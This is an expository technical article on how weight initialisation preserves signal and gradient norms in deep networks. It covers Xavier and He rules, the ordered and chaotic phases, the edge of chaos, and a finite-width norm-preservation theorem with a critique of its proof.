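# Signal preservation at initialisation and the trainability of deep networks

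## Background: what random weights do to signals and gradients

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable weights and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's error. If the random weights shrink or enlarge the numbers passing through the layers, those steps are far too small or far too large, and training may never start. Initialisation means choosing the distribution from which the first weights are drawn. Researchers use the theory of signal propagation to try to predict, from that distribution and the network's shape, whether training will start, how many layers the network can have and how large the training steps can be.

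### The forward and the backward pass

In a fully connected network every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer below. Take a network of depth L and width N, meaning L layers of N neurons each. One layer turns the incoming vector h into

z = Wh + b, and then φ(z).

Here W is an N × N matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and the activation function φ acts on each entry separately. The entries of z, the weighted sums before φ is applied, are called pre-activations. Two common choices for φ are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Running an input through all L layers is called the forward pass.

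Each initial weight comes from a distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of inputs to a neuron (its fan-in). Dividing by N keeps the sum of N random terms from growing with N. The engineer chooses the weight variance σ_w².

A loss function measures the gap between the output and the right answer as a single number, such as the squared difference. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent subtracts η times the corresponding derivative from each weight, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this using the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

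Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient. As Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, lays out, it takes one sweep in each direction. The forward pass stores every layer's h. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and carries an error signal δ down through the layers:

δ = φ′(z) × (W_aboveᵀ δ_above), entry by entry.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weight matrix W is δhᵀ, where h is the layer's input and δ is the error at its pre-activations. The derivative for the weight from neuron j to neuron i is therefore δᵢhⱼ, and the size of the whole gradient is the length of δ times the length of h. The backward pass multiplies the error by the transposes of the random matrices used in the forward pass, so weights that shrink the signal tend to shrink the error too.

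### A hundred multiplications

A factor of 1.1 per layer becomes about 14,000 over 100 layers, and a factor of 0.9 becomes about 0.00003. Over 1,000 layers, a signal stays within a factor of two of its original size only if the factor per layer is within about 0.07 per cent of 1.

Sun illustrates the effect on training with a network of one linear neuron per layer. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the output is the product w₁w₂…w_L and the loss is ½(w₁w₂…w_L − 1)². The derivative with respect to any one weight is the error times the product of all the other weights. With L = 100 and a learning rate of η = 0.01, if every weight starts at 1.1, the derivative is about 170 million and the first step moves each weight to roughly −1.7 million. Starting every weight at 0.9 instead gives a derivative of about −0.00003, and gradient descent needs about 31,000 steps before the output rises away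 from zero.

A layer with hundreds of neurons has no single factor of this kind, since a random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. Averages over many neurons are much steadier, and the infinite-width limit, also called mean-field theory, relies on this. Each pre-activation is a sum of N independent random terms, so it is close to Gaussian for large N, and the theory replaces every average over a layer's neurons with its expected value. A single number, the variance of the pre-activations, then describes how strongly a layer responds to an input, and a short formula computes it from the previous layer's variance. Real layers are finite, and Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) explain in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that the resulting errors grow with the depth-to-width ratio L/N.

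The exponential behaviour appears in real networks. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) built random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and fed them MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured the squared gradient at each layer for values of σ_w² from 1 to 4. The squared gradient shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. The predictions were worst near the setting where the gradient neither shrinks nor grows, mostly because the networks had finite width.

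### Jacobian, sharpness and tangent kernel

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input, or of one layer with respect to another. It is a product with one factor per layer. Its singular values measure how much it stretches small changes along different directions. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the transpose of the same matrix, so the same singular values govern the gradient. Their average can mislead because the largest can grow in proportion to depth even when the mean squared singular value is held at 1, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural networks*.

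Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction, and it limits the learning rate. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so if η exceeds 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last. For a neural network, this limit is only a local guide because the curvature changes as the weights change.

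The tangent kernel concerns pairs of inputs. For a network with one output f, it is

Θ(x, x′) = the sum over all weights w of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w.

With the loss ½(error)², a gradient step on x′ with a small learning rate η changes the output on x by about −η × Θ(x, x′) × the error on x′. In very wide networks, under a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel Θ stays almost constant during training, so its eigenvalues at initialisation determine how fast each component of the training error shrinks. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure trainability by the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and estimate the highest usable learning rate as two divided by the largest eigenvalue.

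All three are easy to compute for Sun's chain of 100 single neurons:

| Every weight equals | Jacobian | Tangent kernel Θ(1, 1) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.00000009 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 14,000 | 16 billion | 31 billion |

When the weights are 1, the signal passes through unchanged, but the sharpness equals the depth, here 100, so the learning rate must stay below 2/100. A very large learning rate might move the weights out of the flat region at 0.9, but it would make training unstable near the solution.

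### The argument and its weak joints

The reasoning goes back to Glorot and Bengio (2010), who asked in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* why plain gradient descent from random weights did so badly on deep networks when networks with unsupervised pre-training did well. Deep networks then had up to five hidden layers, and theirs had 1,000 neurons in each. The standard initialisation at the time amounted to σ_w² = 1/3 and gave a layer's Jacobian an average singular value of about 0.5. Their replacement, now usually called Xavier initialisation, raised this to about 0.8. With it, the test error of a tanh network with five hidden layers fell from 27.15 to 15.60 per cent on a synthetic shape-recognition task, but only from 1.76 to 1.64 per cent on MNIST. They wrote that the gain was "presumably" due to better-preserved magnitudes.

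Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. The forward norm is kept, so no layer saturates or falls silent. A tanh layer saturates when its pre-activations are so large that φ is flat there and φ′ is nearly zero, which blocks the gradient. A layer falls silent when its output shrinks to almost nothing. The part about the norm is mathematics. For ReLU networks Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, prove that one particular weight variance keeps the mean squared length of the signal constant at any depth, while a larger one makes it grow exponentially and a smaller one makes it decay. But this is a mean over random draws, and it describes the network before the first step. Glorot and Bengio watched the top hidden layer of networks with sigmoid activations (an S-shaped function between 0 and 1) saturate soon after training began. With four hidden layers it recovered around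 epoch 100, and with five it never did.

2. The backward norm is kept, so every layer receives a usable gradient. This is mathematics too, with an approximation inside: Schoenholz and colleagues treat the weights in the backward pass as if they were independent of those in the forward pass. That is false, since they are the same weights, but the gradients measured in 240 layers suggest that it does little harm in wide networks.

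3. The first steps change every layer by a comparable amount. For the very first step this follows from the two norms, because each weight gradient has the size of δ times the size of h. Comparable does not mean adequate, however. Glorot and Bengio found weight gradients of nearly equal size in all layers even under the old recipe, which shrank both signals. A layer near the output has a weak h and a strong δ, a layer near the input has the reverse, and the product comes out the same. What suffers is the common level, which falls exponentially as the network gets deeper. And beyond the first step the mathematics gives out, since the weights now depend on the data and the simple variance calculation no longer applies.

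4. Learning begins. This is a hypothesis. Schoenholz and colleagues state it as one in the body of their paper, and only as a necessary condition: information must be able to get through in both directions if the network is to train. Their abstract is bolder and has random networks trainable "precisely when" information can travel through them. The difference matters a good deal, because a necessary condition rules out bad networks and promises nothing about the rest.

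Hanin and Rolnick conjecture a mechanism for the last step. A very small update leaves a weight at its random starting value, and a very large one in effect draws a new random value, so in both cases the weight depends more on chance than on the training loss. This explains why extreme gradients hurt, but not why moderate ones should help, since they may still point in a useless direction, for instance because the network responds to all inputs alike. *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) proposes a signal-preserving recipe and says only that it improves the conditions for training, not that it guarantees convergence.

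An initialisation recipe preserves the norm only in the architecture it was made for. In *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025) trained ReLU networks of width 64 with 5 to 200 layers on MNIST, and Kaiming initialisation, the standard recipe for ReLU, did not train them reliably across depths. Each of their layers contains two weight matrices but only one ReLU. At its usual variance, Kaiming initialisation doubles the mean squared length at every matrix and the ReLU halves it, so each layer doubles it and 200 layers multiply it by about 10⁶⁰. Independent orthogonal matrices also failed, because they preserve length and so nothing offsets the ReLU's halving. The version without skip connections that trained at every depth used a single orthogonal matrix throughout, which makes every layer after the first leave the signal unchanged.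 These results are therefore consistent with the norm argument.

### What "trainable" has meant

Experiments differ widely in what they count as learning. Hanin and Rolnick count the epochs until a network reaches 20 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, where guessing gives about 10, and they stop after 100 epochs. They chose this low threshold to separate networks that never beat chance from networks that have problems later in training. With width equal to depth and a suitable weight variance, a 100-layer network reached the threshold in fewer epochs than a 10-layer one. A network might reach it by adjusting little more than its last layer on top of random features, so a stricter test would require it to beat a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

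Schoenholz and colleagues instead record training accuracy after a set number of SGD steps, either 200 or 14,000 on MNIST and 2,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) measures training accuracy after ten epochs in networks of width 300, and finds that the range of weight and bias variances that give high accuracy narrows as depth rises from 200 to 500 layers. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which both the training loss and a second loss that guards against overfitting must fall below 0.0001, but it allows 20 million steps. A network could easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

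Whether a network is judged untrainable also depends on what the experimenter tried. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a 1,000-layer network with Kaiming initialisation did not train on MNIST at any learning rate tested from 0.00001 to 1. With a different initialisation, a network of the same depth did train.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret early in training, because it depends only on whether the right class has the highest score, whereas the loss depends on the size of the errors. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks with very small initial weights, accuracy can change substantially, sometimes downwards, while the loss hardly changes. Such a network could pass a 20 per cent accuracy threshold if it were tested while its accuracy was rising.

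None of these tests mainly measures generalisation, which is how well a network does on data it has not seen. The networks of Schoenholz and colleagues all reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training data, but on new data they scored 98 per cent on MNIST and only 55 per cent on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues find that in very wide and deep networks with a large weight variance, fitting the training set gets easier with depth while generalisation degrades, until the networks "behave like hash functions" and give similar inputs unrelated outputs. With a small weight variance, training gets harder with depth, but the ability to generalise persists.

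## Choosing the weight variance that keeps norms constant

### The forward rule

In a layer with fan-in n, each pre-activation is a sum of n products, zᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + … + wᵢₙhₙ, if the biases start at zero. The weights are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms in zᵢ² cancel on average, leaving

E[zᵢ²] = n × Var(w) × E[h²],

where E stands for the expected value and E[h²] is the mean square of the layer's inputs. In a linear network h is simply the z of the layer below. The mean square then stays constant if n × Var(w) = 1, so each weight needs a variance of 1/n, which means σ_w² = 1.

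A ReLU layer needs twice the weight variance of a linear layer. Its pre-activations are symmetric around zero and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so E[φ(z)²] = ½E[z²]. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square by ½ × n × Var(w), and keeping it constant requires Var(w) = 2/n, or σ_w² = 2. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived this rule, known as Kaiming or He initialisation, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. For a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope a instead of setting them to zero, they give a variance of 2/((1 + a²)n), which equals the ReLU rule at a = 0 and the linear rule at a = 1.

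The mean square stays constant. ReLU outputs have a positive mean, so their variance is about a third smaller than their mean square. For this reason, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the factor of 2 as an approximation. But the factor is exact on average for the pre-activations, since the sum above contains the full mean square of h, including the part due to the mean.

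For an arbitrary activation function, Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, write the rule as a map from one layer's pre-activation variance q to the next:

q_next = σ_w² × E[φ(√q g)²] + σ_b²,

where g is a standard Gaussian variable and σ_b² is the variance of the biases. With ReLU, σ_w² = 2 and no biases, q_next = q for every q. Whatever size the input has, the network keeps it. That can cause trouble of its own: He and colleagues point out that images with pixel values between −128 and 128 arrive at the output at roughly that size, where the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities can overflow. They suggest normalising the input or shrinking the weights slightly in every layer. Random biases would add σ_b² to q at each layer, which is one reason to start them at zero.

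A constant expected norm is of little use if small deviations from it grow. Price and colleagues study a shifted ReLU, which outputs zero for everything below a positive threshold, so that most activations are zero and the network needs less computation. If a fraction s of the outputs is zero, the weight variance has to be 1/(1 − s), or about 6.7 when 85 per cent are zero. A layer then preserves q if it receives exactly the intended value, but amplifies any slight excess. In a network of finite width, random variation eventually raises q above the intended value, after which it grows exponentially. This made deep networks effectively impossible to train at high sparsity. Capping the activation's output removed the instability, and fully connected networks with 85 per cent of their activations at zero then matched the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks.

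### The backward rule and Glorot's compromise

In the backward pass the sum runs the other way. The error at neuron j is φ′(zⱼ) times the sum of wᵢⱼδᵢ over all the neurons i that receive neuron j's output. Their number m is the fan-out. For ReLU, φ′ is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so, if the errors above are independent of the weights and of φ′,

E[δ²_below] = ½ × m × Var(w) × E[δ²_above].

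The backpropagated error stays constant across layers when the weight variance is 2/m, or 1/m in a linear layer. This matches the forward rule only when neighbouring layers have the same width.

Glorot and Bengio chose a variance of 2/(n + m) for linear layers, which lies between 1/n and 1/m. For a layer with n = 1,000 inputs and m = 250 outputs, the forward rule gives a variance of 0.001, the backward rule 0.004, and Glorot's rule 0.0016. With Glorot's rule, this layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by 1.6 in the forward pass and that of the error by 0.4 in the backward pass. If the next layer widens from 250 to 1,000, the two factors swap, and the pair of layers multiplies both mean squares by 0.64. Fifty such pairs multiply them by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The compromise is harmless when widths are equal or change slowly, but it fails in a deep network whose widths alternate.

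Using one of the two pure rules throughout avoids this, as He and colleagues show. Under the backward rule, each layer multiplies the mean square of the forward signal by n/m. Since one layer's m is the next layer's n, the product over all layers reduces to the first width divided by the last. A network that widens from 64 to 512 ends up with an eighth of the original mean square, however many layers lie between. All the models in their paper could be trained with either rule.

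*Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends the forward rule for ReLU networks because, in its experiments, networks trained faster and more stably with a weight variance of 2/n than with Xavier initialisation. But Xavier initialisation also lacks the factor of 2 for ReLU, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fan-in from the effect of that factor.

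Preserving the length of the whole vector, instead of the size of a typical entry, requires a weight variance based on fan-out instead of fan-in. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 250 outputs that keeps the typical entry the same size loses three quarters of the squared length because it has fewer entries. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) derives a length-preserving variance of 1/m for linear layers, where m is the fan-out, and warns that this rule can make single neurons unstable next to extreme bottlenecks or very wide layers. Papers on "norm preservation" use both conventions, so "He initialisation" can mean a variance of 2/n in one paper, where n is the fan-in, and 2/m in another.

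### The 30-layer comparison of 2015

Before these rules came into use, image networks were commonly initialised with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. Kaiming He and colleagues analysed the effect of this choice on a network with ten convolutional layers from the VGG group at Oxford. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of pixels. Its fan-in is the number of pixels in the patch times the number of input channels, and its fan-out is the number of pixels times the number of output channels. For this network, the backward rule gives standard deviations from 0.059 in the narrow early layers to 0.021 in the wide late ones. With 0.01 in every layer, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 17,000 between the tenth layer and the second. He and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the VGG group's difficulties in training deep models directly. The group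 had instead trained a shallower network first and used its weights to initialise the deeper ones.

"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" compares its rule, a weight variance of 2/n for a layer with n inputs, with Xavier initialisation on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Without the factor of 2, the signal's length shrinks by a factor of √2 at every ReLU layer.

| Layers | Loss of length under Xavier | Training with Xavier | Training with He initialisation |
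|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 130 | 33.90 per cent final error | 33.82 per cent final error |
| 22 | 2,000 | Error falls, but later | Error falls |
| 30 | 33,000 | Stalls | Error falls |

A network counted as trainable if its classification error came down at all. The 30-layer network with Xavier initialisation failed this test, even with more epochs, and its measured gradients were vanishing. The results fit the norm argument, but they also show that training can tolerate some shrinkage, since a factor of 2,000 delayed learning without preventing it. The limit depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, so it cannot be derived from the theory of norms alone. Rescaling the gradients afterwards is only a partial remedy. Glorot and Bengio tried methods that set a separate learning rate for each weight from estimates of curvature or gradient variance. These improved networks with the old initialisation,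 but networks with the new one still did better.

He initialisation made the 30-layer network trainable, but its error was 38.56 per cent, compared with 33.82 per cent for the 14-layer network. He and colleagues found no benefit from extreme depth in these experiments.

The choice between the two rules matters less in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signal to a standard size. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) reports that with layer normalisation before each ReLU, the difference between He and Xavier initialisation hardly affected training. The neurons in its networks have different numbers of inputs, and it was important to set the weight variance for all of them from the layer's mean fan-in. Setting each neuron's variance from its own fan-in would equalise the forward signal but unbalance the backward one.

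### Measuring the norms

The check takes one forward and one backward pass and no training.

1. Draw the initial weights and take a batch of real inputs, scaled as they will be in training.
2. Run the forward pass and record the length of each layer's output for each input. If widths differ, divide by the square root of the width.
3. Compute the loss, run the backward pass, and record the length of the error δ at each layer and the size of each weight gradient.
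4. Repeat with a few other random seeds.

Weight decay, a common loss term that pulls all weights towards zero, should be off during the check. He and colleagues note that weight decay keeps the total gradient from vanishing even when the part from the data has nearly vanished.

In a ReLU network with 30 layers of equal and very large width, setting σ_w² = 2 keeps the expected length of the signal equal to that of the input at every layer, and the expected length of the backpropagated error equal to that of the error at the last layer. The relative lengths below for other values of σ_w² come from multiplying the squared length by σ_w²/2 at each layer.

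| Layer | Signal, σ_w² = 1 | Error, σ_w² = 1 | Weight gradient, σ_w² = 1 | Signal, σ_w² = 3 | Error, σ_w² = 3 | Weight gradient, σ_w² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 1.2 | 360 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | 7.6 | 58 | 360 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.00004 | 58 | 7.6 | 360 |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 1 | 0.00004 | 440 | 1 | 360 |

The weight gradient column is the easiest to misread because the gradients are similar in size across layers in both unhealthy networks, as they were under the old initialisation that Glorot and Bengio tested. Someone who only compared weight gradients between layers would find nothing wrong.

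A healthy printout still shows some variation in length across layers. With 512 neurons per layer, the length at layer 30 commonly differs from the input's by about a quarter, and whether it is longer or shorter changes with the seed. A steady slope on a logarithmic scale that persists across seeds suggests that the weight variance is wrong. A jump at a single layer more likely comes from a mistake in that layer, such as computing the fan-in from the wrong dimension of the weight matrix. A flat printout does not show whether the network still responds differently to different inputs.

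Developers of large language models use a version of this check. For OLMo 2, a family of open models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes passing 50 random documents through an untrained model and recording activations and gradients at the first and last layers. The developers average these over documents and positions in the text, and compute a growth exponent,

λ = (1/number of layers) × ln(length at the last layer / length at the first).

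A healthy λ is close to zero. In the table above, the signal at σ_w² = 1 has λ = −0.35. The previous OLMo model gave later layers smaller weights, while OLMo 2 gives every weight a standard deviation of 0.02. The 7-billion-parameter model has a width of 4,096, so for a matrix with that many inputs, σ_w² = 1.6. The new scheme had exponents closer to zero at every width tested. In a training run that the developers had deliberately made unstable, it produced no loss spikes and reduced their gradient spike index from 0.40 to 0.03, though the loss fell slightly more slowly.

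This is good evidence that the check is useful for choosing between two initialisations. However, the procedure averages the vectors before taking their length, which keeps only what the documents have in common. If a network made the documents' vectors more and more alike, λ for the activations would be positive even if no single document's vector grew.

### A guarantee for finite width

The rules so far fix only an average over random draws, and individual networks can behave very differently from that average. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) considers leaky ReLU networks that are only two neurons wide, with slope 0.1. He initialisation keeps their mean squared length constant, yet in almost every such network the signal shrinks by more than half per layer. This raises the question of how wide a network has to be before its own norms, and not just the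 average, stay constant.

Arpit and Bengio (2019) describe two properties in *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks*. Activation norm equality means that every layer's output has about the same length as the network's input, ‖hₗ‖ ≈ ‖x‖. Gradient norm equality means that the size of every layer's weight gradient is about ‖δ_L‖ × ‖x‖, the length of the last layer's error times the length of the input. The second property follows from the first if the error also keeps its length as it propagates backward, because the size of a layer's weight gradient is the length of the error at that layer times the length of the layer's input.

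The proof starts with one ReLU layer of width N and one fixed input. The squared length of the output is a sum of N independent terms, each of which is zero half of the time and a squared Gaussian otherwise. A standard technique for such sums, the Chernoff bound, shows that the squared length changes by more than a fraction ε with probability at most

2 exp(−N c(ε)), where c(ε) = ε/4 + ln(2/(1 + √(1 + ε))).

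For small ε, c(ε) is about 3ε²/32, so halving the permitted error takes four times the width. Now apply this to each of L layers and each of K inputs, and add up the failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − 2KL exp(−N c(ε)), every layer is within its margin for every input, and multiplying the margins gives

(1 − ε)^L ‖x‖² ≤ ‖h_L‖² ≤ (1 + ε)^L ‖x‖².

Arpit and Bengio also prove that the squared length of every layer's weight gradient lies within the same two factors of ‖δ_L‖² × ‖x‖². The failure probability doubles to 4KL exp(−N c(ε)) because twice as many events can fail. The theorem assumes equal widths because keeping lengths constant requires a weight variance of 2/fan-out in the forward pass and 2/fan-in in the backward pass. It also relies on the usual approximation for the backward pass, which treats the error from the layer above as independent of the weights it passes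 through and of which neurons are active.

The measurements support the approximation. In networks with 10 layers and widths from 100 to 4,060, given 2,000 random inputs, both ratios were close to 1 under He initialisation and came closer as width grew. Under Glorot's rule, neither property held. In 20-layer networks with widths drawn at random around 1,000, the gradient ratio was further from 1 the more the widths varied.

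The theorem requires very wide layers. With L = 100 and ε = 0.01, the squared length at the end may lie anywhere between 0.37 and 2.7 times that of the input, which is a loose requirement. Even so, for a single input and a failure probability of 1 per cent, solving 200 exp(−N c(0.01)) = 0.01, with c(0.01) = 0.0000093, gives a width of about 1.06 million neurons in every layer. The gradient version of the theorem requires 1.14 million.

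The theorem requires 300 times as many neurons per layer as a rough calculation suggests are needed. In one layer, the squared length has a relative variance of 5/N. The logarithm of the squared length after L layers is a sum of L independent contributions, so it is roughly Gaussian with variance 5L/N. About 3,500 neurons per layer are therefore enough to keep the squared length between 0.37 and 2.7 times its starting value in 99 per cent of networks.

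Most of the excess comes from how the theorem combines the layers. It requires each of the 100 layers to be accurate to within 1 per cent and allows for all 100 errors having the same sign, whereas random errors largely cancel. Keeping every layer within 1 per cent would take about 760,000 neurons, so the one-layer bound is nearly tight. The excess grows with depth. To keep the total error fixed, the theorem needs a width that grows slightly faster than L², but a width proportional to L is enough according to the variance formula and a result of Hanin and Rolnick.

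Arpit and Bengio's test of tightness makes the one-layer bound look looser than it is. They plotted the mean distortion of a layer's length against the ε that their bound gives for a 5 per cent failure probability. At width 500 the expected mean distortion is about 4 per cent, while the bound allows 30 per cent. But the bound concerns the squared length, which doubles small distortions, and it has to cover 95 per cent of cases rather than the average one. The distortion in squared length that 95 per cent of cases stay within is about 20 per cent, which is the figure comparable to the bound's 30 per cent.

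### An infinite stream of inputs

The number of inputs K appears in the failure probability, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an unlimited stream of data. Arpit and Bengio therefore prove a second version that holds for all inputs in a d-dimensional subspace at once. For a single layer, they lay a fine grid over the subspace, apply the one-layer bound to each grid point, and show that every other input is close enough to a grid point for the guarantee to extend to it. The required width grows roughly in proportion to d, because the number of grid points is exponential in d.

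The proof extends the result from one layer to many on the grounds that the first layer's outputs again lie in a d-dimensional subspace, so the same reasoning applies to the second layer, and so on. This step fails even when d = 1. The inputs are then the multiples t of one vector. Suppose the first layer has two neurons and turns t into the pre-activations (t, −2t). ReLU gives (1, 0) for t = 1 and (0, 2) for t = −1, and no one-dimensional subspace contains both. The formula in the proof takes the outputs to be only the pre-activation vectors with no negative entries, which here leaves just the zero vector.

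Covering the outputs with finitely many d-dimensional pieces repairs the argument, but the bound on the number of pieces grows with width and depth. Each neuron divides the input subspace into a side where it is active and a side where it outputs zero. Within any region where no neuron switches, the layer is linear, so the outputs from that region lie in a d-dimensional subspace. N neurons create at most roughly N^(d−1) such regions, and each further layer can divide every region again, which gives up to about N^((d−1)(L−1)) pieces before the last layer. The earlier layers fix these pieces before the next layer's weights are drawn, so one can apply the one-layer result to each piece and add up the failure probabilities. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes the same method of counting linear pieces and summing over them in proofs about recovering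 signals with ReLU networks.

The required width depends on the logarithm of the number of pieces, which is about (d − 1)(L − 1) ln N. In the original statement, for a fixed ε, depth enters only through ln L. After the repair, the required width grows slightly faster than the product of depth and dimension. With d = 10, L = 100, ε = 0.01 and a 1 per cent failure probability, the published formula gives about 83 million neurons per layer and the repaired one about 20 billion. The extra width is not needed when d = 1, because scaling an input by a positive number scales every layer's output by the same number. The whole line therefore reduces to two inputs, x and −x, which the theorem for finite data covers.

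So some finite width still preserves the length of every input in a subspace at once. The corrected width is probably much larger than necessary, because it treats neighbouring pieces as unrelated, although they meet at their edges and the network changes continuously from one to the next.

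## Checking that different inputs stay distinguishable

A network can keep the length of every input and still lose the differences between inputs. For example, a very wide ReLU network with weight variance σ_w² = 2 keeps lengths constant. When two inputs at right angles pass through it, the correlation between their responses, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, rises from 0 to 0.87 after 10 layers and 0.99 after 50. The last layer then receives almost the same vector for both inputs, and checking norms would not reveal this because both vectors still have the right length.

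### Recursions for two inputs

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) works out how the correlation between the pre-activations for two inputs, a and b, changes from one layer to the next. The correlation is c = q_ab/√(q_a q_b), where q_a and q_b are the variances of the pre-activations for a and b, and q_ab is their covariance, the average over neurons of the product of the two pre-activations.

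The same weights act on both inputs. Multiply one neuron's pre-activation for a by its pre-activation for b and average over the random weights. As with a single input, the cross terms cancel, which leaves N equal terms plus the variance of the bias. At infinite width the two pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. Each variance follows the map already given for a single input, and the covariance follows

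q_ab,next = σ_w² × E[φ(u_a) φ(u_b)] + σ_b²,

where u_a = √q_a g₁ and u_b = √q_b (c g₁ + √(1 − c²) g₂), and g₁ and g₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The formula for u_b is just a way of producing two Gaussian variables with correlation c.

With tanh and nonzero biases, the variance converges to a fixed value q* whatever the length of the input. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, Poole and colleagues found that lengths often settled within 4 layers, while correlations typically took about 20. We can therefore set both variances to q* and treat the covariance recursion as a map from the correlation c in one layer to the correlation c_next in the next. Identical inputs stay identical, so the map sends 1 to 1. The behaviour of a deep network depends on what the map does to values just below 1.

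### The growth factor and the two phases

Suppose two inputs differ so little that a neuron's pre-activations are z and z + ε. After the activation function the difference is about φ′(z)ε. The next layer multiplies these differences by independent random weights and adds them up, and the bias cancels because it is the same for both inputs. The mean squared difference therefore grows by the factor

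χ₁ = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q* g)²].

If two responses each have variance q* and their correlation is c, their mean squared difference is 2q*(1 − c). So χ₁ is also the factor by which a layer multiplies 1 − c when c is close to 1, which makes it the slope of the correlation map at c = 1.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. The responses to any two inputs grow more alike with each layer, so a very deep network computes an almost constant function. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Tiny differences grow until the correlation reaches a value c* below 1, which is the same for all pairs of distinct inputs, so two nearly identical photographs produce responses as different as those to two unrelated ones. In both phases, the final correlation does not depend on how similar the inputs were.

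Biases push a network towards order because they add the same number to both responses, while large weights push a tanh network towards chaos. Poole and colleagues illustrated this with a circle of inputs, which contracted towards a point in the ordered phase and became a tangled curve in the chaotic phase. They regarded chaos as a strength because the tangled curve's curvature grows exponentially with depth, and no shallow network can reproduce such a curve efficiently. But a network that can represent complicated functions may still be hard to train.

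The edge of chaos is the set of weight and bias variances at which χ₁ = 1. To find it for a given σ_b², Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, start from q = 0 and repeatedly replace q by

σ_b² + E[φ(√q g)²]/E[φ′(√q g)²]

until it stops changing. The weight variance on the edge is then 1/E[φ′(√q g)²]. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, this gives q* ≈ 0.57 and σ_w² ≈ 1.76. The calculation assumes infinite width, and the edge moves when the width is finite, the subject of *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026). Not every point on the edge is equally good either: far enough along it, saturation of tanh starts to impede training, according to *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023).

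### The same factor in the backward pass

Squaring the backpropagated error and averaging over the weights gives, for layers of equal width,

E[δ²_below] = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q* g)²] × E[δ²_above] = χ₁ × E[δ²_above].

This again treats the backward weights as independent of the forward ones. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase, where χ₁ < 1, and explode in the chaotic phase, where χ₁ > 1. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.95 shrinks the squared gradient to 0.6 per cent of its original size, while χ₁ = 1.05 multiplies it by about 130.

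Schoenholz and colleagues also computed the covariance between the gradients for two different inputs. Each layer multiplies it by σ_w² × E[φ′(u_a) φ′(u_b)], which is the slope of the correlation map at the current value of c. In the chaotic phase this slope is below 1 once c has reached c*, although χ₁ is above 1. Each input then has a large gradient, but the gradients for different inputs are almost unrelated, so a step that reduces the error on one image does little to reduce it on a similar one.

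### The depth scale

Once the correlation is near its limit c*, each layer multiplies the remaining distance |c − c*| by the slope λ of the map at c*. The distance therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−l/ξ), where l counts layers and

ξ = −1/ln λ.

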